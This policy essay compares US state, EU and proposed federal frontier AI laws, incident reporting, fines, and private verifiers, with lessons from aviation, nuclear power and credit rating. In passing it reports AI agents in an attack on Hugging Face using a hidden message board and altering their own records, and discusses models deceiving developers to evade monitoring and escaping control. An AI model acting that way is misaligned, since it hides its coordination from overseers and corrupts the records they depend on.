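Regulators can also become too close to the companies they oversee, a problem called *regulatory capture*. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* has a section on the agency's history of bias in Boeing's favour. In 2001, the NRC planned to order the Davis-Besse nuclear plant to shut down for an inspection but let it run for several more weeks. Workers then found a hole in the reactor's lid, and the agency's inspector general concluded that concern for the owner's finances was a large part of the reason for the delay.

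Regulatory capture can happen without corruption. According to DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification*, the FAA did not have enough staff or expertise to oversee the changes to MCAS, so it had to trust people who had that expertise. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty, since frontier developers can pay its best specialists far more than a government would. A separate body that investigates accidents can expose capture afterwards, as the NTSB does in aviation, but this helps only if there is still time to learn from the accident.

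Excessive caution can do more harm than any of these, and that harm is easy to overlook. After Fukushima, Germany immediately closed eight reactors and planned to close the rest. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated that coal and gas plants replaced much of the lost electricity and that their pollution killed about 1,100 more people a year. If ten reactors each had a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of core damage, closing them would prevent an average of one accident every 1,000 years. That accident would have to kill more than a million people to outweigh the deaths from pollution over the same period.

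Germany's decision to close reactors was political, and many of the reactors met the regulator's safety standards, so the decision is weak evidence against safety limits as such. But a limit that ignores benefits can produce the same error. HSE deliberately ignores benefits when a risk falls in its "unacceptable" region, and allows exceptions only for special reasons.

An AI regulator would be too strict if it refused a model that could prevent many deaths because the developer could not prove that the risk was as low as 1 in 5 billion. It would be too lenient if it licensed the model based on a calculation that assumed safeguards fail independently and people behave predictably. A sensible regulator would set limits that tests can verify, require further safeguards wherever they are cheap, and compare the remaining risk with the alternatives people would use, or the harm they would suffer,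 if it refused the licence.

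## What frontier AI laws require

Legislators have so far asked much less of AI developers than regulators ask of companies that build reactors or airliners. California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to publish a safety plan, follow it, and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act also requires them to reduce the risks from their most capable models, and lets officials take a model off the market. None of these laws limits the acceptable probability of a catastrophe. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would come closer, but would leave most of the checking to private companies.

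### Four laws compared

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York and Illinois copied most of it. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Developers there must register from January 2027, but the requirements for safety plans and audits start in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

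The EU's duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties. Most frontier developers signed its safety chapter, though Meta refused. A company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies.

The American entries below come from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois text is the engrossed version, which predates the governor's signature.

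| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, from one incident | Same | Same | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Same | Providers of the most capable models, presumed to include any trained with over 10²⁵ operations |
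| Duties before harm | Publish and follow a safety plan; publish risk assessments by the day of release | Same, and register with the state | Same, and register with the state | Test models, assess and reduce their risks, and protect them from theft |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
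| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 | Outside evaluation under the Code, with exceptions |
| Power to stop a system | None | None, once the developer has registered | None, once the developer has registered | The Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

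In all three states, the incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. These conditions match the main routes to catastrophe fairly well.

The dollar threshold fits less well. It counts only property damage and excludes falls in share prices. If an attack on a power grid destroyed $300 million of equipment and cost businesses $20 billion in lost sales, a court might decide that the attack fell below the threshold. The harm must also come from a single incident. A flaw that cost each of a million customers $5,000 over several months would do $5 billion of damage, but lawyers could argue about whether that was a single incident.

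### Plans without a minimum standard

All four laws require developers to act before anyone is hurt, which liability alone does not. But the states mostly regulate what a developer says about its precautions and let it choose the precautions themselves. A safety plan in California must describe how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what it does then, and how it protects the model from theft, but the company makes these choices itself. If the tail company stated in its plan that it would not buy the $100 million safeguard, and explained why, it would comply.

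A developer can also weaken its plan, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must publish its assessment of a new model by the day of release, so officials may first read about a danger when customers can already use the model.

The state laws do not set a limit on acceptable risk either. They define a catastrophic risk as one that is "foreseeable and material", which could mean a yearly chance of 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. The legislature's first version of the RAISE Act would have banned the release of any model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but the amended Act dropped the ban. Although that standard was vague, a court could have applied it to a reckless release.

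The European Code comes closer to setting a limit on risk. A developer must define in advance the levels of risk it will accept, and must not proceed with a model that exceeds them. The developer proposes these levels, but the Commission can challenge them. None of these laws has an equivalent of the British limit of once in 5,000 years for an accident that kills 50 people, even though the three states' laws use almost the same number of victims as their starting point.

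This caution has a reasonable defence. Legislators who wrote a detailed standard in 2025 would have based it on models that are now out of date. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also already had safety policies that met many of SB 53's requirements, according to the LessWrong post *Introducing SB53.info*. Turning a voluntary promise into a legal duty makes it harder to abandon quietly. A published plan also gives courts a benchmark they would otherwise lack when victims sue a developer for negligence.

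### Unreleased models and near misses

SB 53 also covers models that a developer has not released, such as the one mainly responsible for the July attack on Hugging Face. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from developing and storing a model, and the safety plan must cover the company's own use of its models. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of the risk from that use.

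The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. In New York, the state must agree to that alternative schedule. The summaries were originally meant to be public, but amendments made them confidential, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

The revenue threshold leaves a larger gap. A company that earns less than $500 million a year could avoid almost every duty, even if it spends billions of dollars of investors' money on a dangerous model. A smaller developer must still report incidents and publish basic facts about any model it releases, but the penalty clauses in all three states apply only to large developers. The EU has no revenue threshold, but its rules apply mainly to models on the European market, so they may not cover a model that a company never offers there.

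The reporting rules would also miss most near misses. The three states count a "critical safety incident" only if it fits one of four descriptions:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
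- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so only the last description could apply. OpenAI's agents used a hidden message board and altered some of their records, which looks like deception. But the law makes an exception for tests designed to produce deception, and a company could argue that the exception covers a hacking test. If the attack counted, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report it to California, 15 days after discovering its part in the attack. Under New York's rule, it would have had until 23 July.

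The Assembly committee's analysis shows that the omission was deliberate, since amendments narrowed some kinds of incident to those that cause harm. Companies therefore do not have to report trivial faults, but regulators also do not receive reports of the precursors from which the nuclear and aviation industries learned most. If an open internet connection let an agent escape, the third description would cover the incident only if the escape injured someone.

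### Who checks the developer

California relies on the developer's own account of its assessments. The developer must disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but the law doesn't require their involvement. An earlier version of the bill required an independent auditor. New York created an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further reporting rules. Developers fund the office, which could become a capable regulator, but it cannot refuse to register a company because its models are dangerous. A developer that operates without registering faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

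Illinois is the first state to require an annual independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as part of a wider shift from disclosure to verification. The auditor must have experience with frontier AI safety, must see the unredacted documents, and cannot have a financial interest in the developer. The developer may pay the auditor, but the amount cannot depend on the result. The developer may also forbid the auditor to copy documents or take notes. It must publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days.

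The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act, including by following its own plan, but not whether the plan is good enough. An auditor could correctly certify that the tail company had followed its plan in full, even if that left a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a $1 trillion catastrophe.

The European Code comes closer to an independent judgement of the danger itself, because it calls for outside evaluators to test the model. A developer can skip this step if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The Commission can also test a model itself or appoint experts to do so.

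### Whether the fines deter

A company that thinks only about money will break a rule if that is cheaper than obeying it. Suppose non-compliance saves it S, the fine is F, and the chance of being caught and fined is q. The fine deters the company only if

qF > S

SB 53's largest fine is $1 million. If an honest risk report costs $500,000 to prepare, the fine is enough to deter cheating as long as the chance of detection is above 50%. But if a developer promises a $100 million safeguard in its plan and secretly leaves it out, the fine is too small even if detection is certain, because it is a hundredth of what the developer saves.

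| Rule | Largest fine | Chance of detection needed to protect a $100 million saving |
|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | Impossible |
| New York or Illinois, repeat violation | $3 million | Impossible |
| New York before the amendment, repeat violation | $30 million | Impossible |
| EU, for a company with Anthropic's 2026 revenue | about $1 billion | about 10% |

The last row uses the $33.2 billion that Anthropic took in by September. A fine of 3% of that amount would be about $1 billion, and a fine based on the full year would be higher.

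California legislators cut the state's maximum fine from $10 million, and New York legislators cut theirs from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The table shows that restoring the old maximums would make little difference to a decision about an expensive safeguard.

A California prosecutor could count several violations, but with a 20% chance of detecting each, it would take 500 violations at the full $1 million for the expected fines to match the $100 million. Detection is also likely to be difficult. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation expected enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

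Whistleblower protection may be the most useful of these requirements. All three states' laws address safety plans, and only insiders could know that a company had broken its plan. SB 53 protects employees responsible for safety who report a violation. If ten of these employees know about a violation and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. If only three know, it is about 14%. The protection does not cover contractors, and a company can limit how many employees know.

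These sums leave out the damage a public violation would do to a company's reputation, which could cost far more than $1 million. This matters most for publicly traded companies. But investors and customers can react only to violations they hear about, so reputational damage raises F without raising q.

Unlike liability, fines for missing safeguards can deter a company from skipping precautions even when no court could make it pay for the resulting catastrophe. A court that waits for the catastrophe would need to collect $1 trillion, while a regulator with a 20% chance of catching the missing safeguard would need a fine of only a little over $500 million, which Anthropic could easily pay, but none of the three states has used fines this way.

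Even the European fine would not deter a developer if competition were strong enough. In the earlier two-developer game, going fast was worth $40 billion, or forty times the fine. The Commission's power to take a model off the European market would matter much more in that case, because it removes the profit that made speed worthwhile. However, the developer could still use the model in its own laboratories in California.

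### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) would create a federal regulator, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) introduced it in July 2026. The bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) uses the states' definition of catastrophic risk with small changes, and groups developers of frontier models by their revenue and their spending on AI over the past three years.

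| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety plan, with a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also have a licensed verifier judge whether the plan and safeguards are adequate |

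The bill in the last row fills the gap in the Illinois audit. It also requires developers to reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

No other law in the comparison has a public standard of this kind, but the test is easy to pass. If the tail company's model brings the public $50 billion of benefits a year, it passes, because its expected catastrophic loss is $1 billion. It would still pass if the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe rose from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 25. It would also pass without the $100 million safeguard that saves $500 million a year, because the test compares total benefits with total risk and ignores whether a cheap precaution could lower the risk. Britain's "as low as reasonably practicable" rule would make the company buy the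 safeguard. The Under Secretary could demand more through the minimum requirements for safety plans, but the bill's definition does not oblige anyone to do so.

The bill covers near misses much better than state laws do. Companies would have to report any loss of control of a model and any theft of its weights, even if no one is hurt. OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the Hugging Face attack under the bill.

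Its thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending have the opposite weakness, because the Under Secretary may raise them but has no stated power to lower them. If better methods let a company build a dangerous model with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it. A company with no revenue would not need the verifier or the safety plan, however much it spent.

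Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), and state attorneys general could help enforce them. A year-long violation would cost up to $365 million. A fine of that size would deter a developer from skipping the $100 million safeguard if the chance of detection were above 27%, so daily fines would deter far more than New York's higher fine for repeat offences.

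The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. Another tracker, PolicyRisk, lists a maximum civil penalty of $10 million for disobeying such an order and mentions possible criminal charges. For a company that expected to earn billions from the model, the criminal charges would be the main deterrent. The power would also work only if someone recognised the danger in time, which OpenAI failed to do in July.

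### The fight over state laws

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have blocked state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June. *Preemption* is the legal term for federal law overriding state law. Also in June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the block, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

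The FRONTIER Act's version is narrower. It would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists the Act's exceptions, which are general laws, protections for children and rules for those who use AI. But risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting make up most of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

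Companies want one set of rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued at a debate on 1 December that inconsistent state laws burden small businesses most. That may be true of AI laws in general, since his group counted 131 passed by states in 2025. But it is a weak argument against the frontier laws, which exempt small businesses from nearly all requirements and hardly differ from one another. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed using the three states' approach as the basis of a national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism".

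At the same debate, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, said, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." His point is stronger for tail risks than for most others. If Congress sets a weak standard and bars states from exceeding it, nobody can correct the mistake until Congress acts again, and it usually acts after a disaster. But no state has set a limit on risk or given itself the power to stop a model, so a federal law that did both could be worth some loss of state power.

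On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a compromise under which state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Someone would have to decide which laws are more protective, and a state law that required faster reports but no audits would be stricter in one respect and laxer in another.

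At the start of December 2026 the bill had not become law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. The current Congress ends in early January, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. Democrats will then control both houses, which improves the chances of a stricter bill, but President Trump could veto it.

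Two stricter proposals would do more about a dangerous model than require its developer to describe it. Amodei's November proposal would also require developers to wait before using a new model to build the next one. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants compulsory incident reports, liability rules, and government authority to halt the release of catastrophically risky models.

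The main federal measure for now is a White House accord that Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for safety, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, so both F and q are zero in the deterrence sum, apart from any harm to a company's reputation.

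### Private regulators

The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers put an older idea into practice. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments require AI companies to buy oversight from private regulators. The government would set a target, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators that showed they could meet it. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods.

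Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a voluntary system in which developers certified by an authorised private body would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would similarly have given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits over injury and property damage.

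The main arguments for private regulators are their expertise and speed. These regulators can pay specialists more than a government can, and can change a test in a week without waiting for a new rule. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation praises the FRONTIER Act on these grounds, because it avoids writing detailed technical standards into law, and calls it the most promising proposal so far. The nonprofit Fathom likes that the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work failed.

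Protecting certified companies from lawsuits is riskier than requiring certification and keeping them liable. In the earlier liability model, a company with $237 billion spends $78 million a year on care because it could be sued, which leaves a yearly risk of about 1 in 4,700. If a certificate protected the company from lawsuits and the verifier required only $35 million of care, the company would cut its spending to that amount and the risk would rise to 1 in 2,000. If the verifier required $150 million, the risk would fall to 1 in 20,000. The risk would then depend on how strict the verifier is, and the developer chooses the verifier.

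Competition among verifiers works against strict review. Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw and each of five honest verifiers independently has a 20% chance of missing it. If the developer can go from one verifier to the next until one approves the model, it has a 67% chance of getting approval.

In most markets, bad inspectors eventually lose their reputation, but a verifier of tail risks may never face the event that would expose it. For example, a lax verifier's clients might each have a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of catastrophe, and a strict verifier's clients a 1 in 20,000 risk. If each verifier oversees five developers for ten years, the lax one has a 95% chance of seeing no catastrophe and the strict one has a 99.8% chance. If leniency attracts an extra $5 million a year in fees, and a catastrophe would cost the lax verifier a licence worth $200 million, it gains $50 million over the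 decade and loses an average of about $10 million.

### What happened to the credit-rating agencies

Credit-rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) are private companies that judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors originally paid for the ratings, but in the early 1970s the agencies began charging borrowers instead. Regulators also wrote the ratings into law, for example by letting banks hold less capital against highly rated bonds. The agencies were therefore private verifiers paid by the borrowers they rated, and their approval had legal value.

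For ordinary company bonds this worked fairly well, because enough companies default every year to show whether low-rated bonds are riskier. In the 2000s the agencies relied on their reputation to rate a new kind of bond, backed by thousands of home loans. These bonds would be safe unless house prices fell across the whole country at once, which had not happened since the 1930s. In their models, the agencies treated such a fall as very unlikely.

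The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that Moody's gave its highest rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. House prices then fell nationwide, and Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given that rating in 2006. Until prices fell, careless ratings had looked as successful as careful ones.

The credit rating agencies had a strong reason to give generous ratings, because a few large banks supplied most of their business and a bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another. Verifiers of frontier AI would have even fewer clients. But the agencies also made an honest mistake about how closely house prices in different cities were connected, and a verifier with no conflict of interest can make the same kind of mistake.

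The credit rating agencies S&P and Moody's stayed in business after losing their reputations. S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle claims over its ratings, and Moody's agreed to pay about $864 million in 2017. Together with Fitch, they still issue more than 90% of the ratings from agencies registered in the United States. This weakens the argument that the threat of going out of business will keep AI verifiers careful, since a government may hesitate to close one of the few organisations that know how to do the work.

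Some differences favour the verifiers. The FRONTIER Act would require them to be independent of the AI industry and to disclose where their money comes from. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if its methods became obsolete, or if models it had approved turned out not to meet the standard, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Revocation would not require a catastrophe, but someone other than the verifier would have to discover that the model fell short.

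### Checking the verifiers

The most direct remedy for a verifier's conflict of interest is to stop developers from choosing their verifiers. In 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a plan by Al Franken and Roger Wicker to have a public board assign credit rating agencies to complex securities. Congress replaced the plan with a study in the final law, and clients still choose their own rating agencies.

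There is good evidence that assigning auditors helps. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to hire the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

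An AI regulator could copy all three changes, and Illinois's ban on pay that depends on the result is a small step in that direction. Repeating the measurement is the hardest to copy, because nobody can measure a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk the way a second auditor can take another reading from the same chimney. The regulator could still repeat the tests behind the verifier's judgement, such as whether a novice can get past a model's safeguards.

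Catastrophes are too rare to show which verifiers are good, even over a decade, so a regulator could also test verifiers on models with deliberately planted flaws. Suppose it gives each verifier twenty models, each with a hidden flaw, and requires the verifier to find at least fifteen of the flaws. A good verifier that finds 90% of flaws will pass 99% of the time, while a poor one that finds half will pass only 2% of the time.

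In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth failed, but it could only talk to the model, without access to its inner workings or training data, so a verifier's access may matter as much as its skill.

Tests that use planted flaws can only measure whether verifiers catch the kinds of flaws somebody has already imagined. The rating agencies would probably have passed a test based on the defaults of the 1990s. To catch a mistake that every verifier shares, a government needs its own experts who are free to question the assumptions behind the tests. Britain's AISI does some of this work. If the United States licensed private verifiers to avoid paying for such experts, it would have no one to tell it when to revoke a licence.
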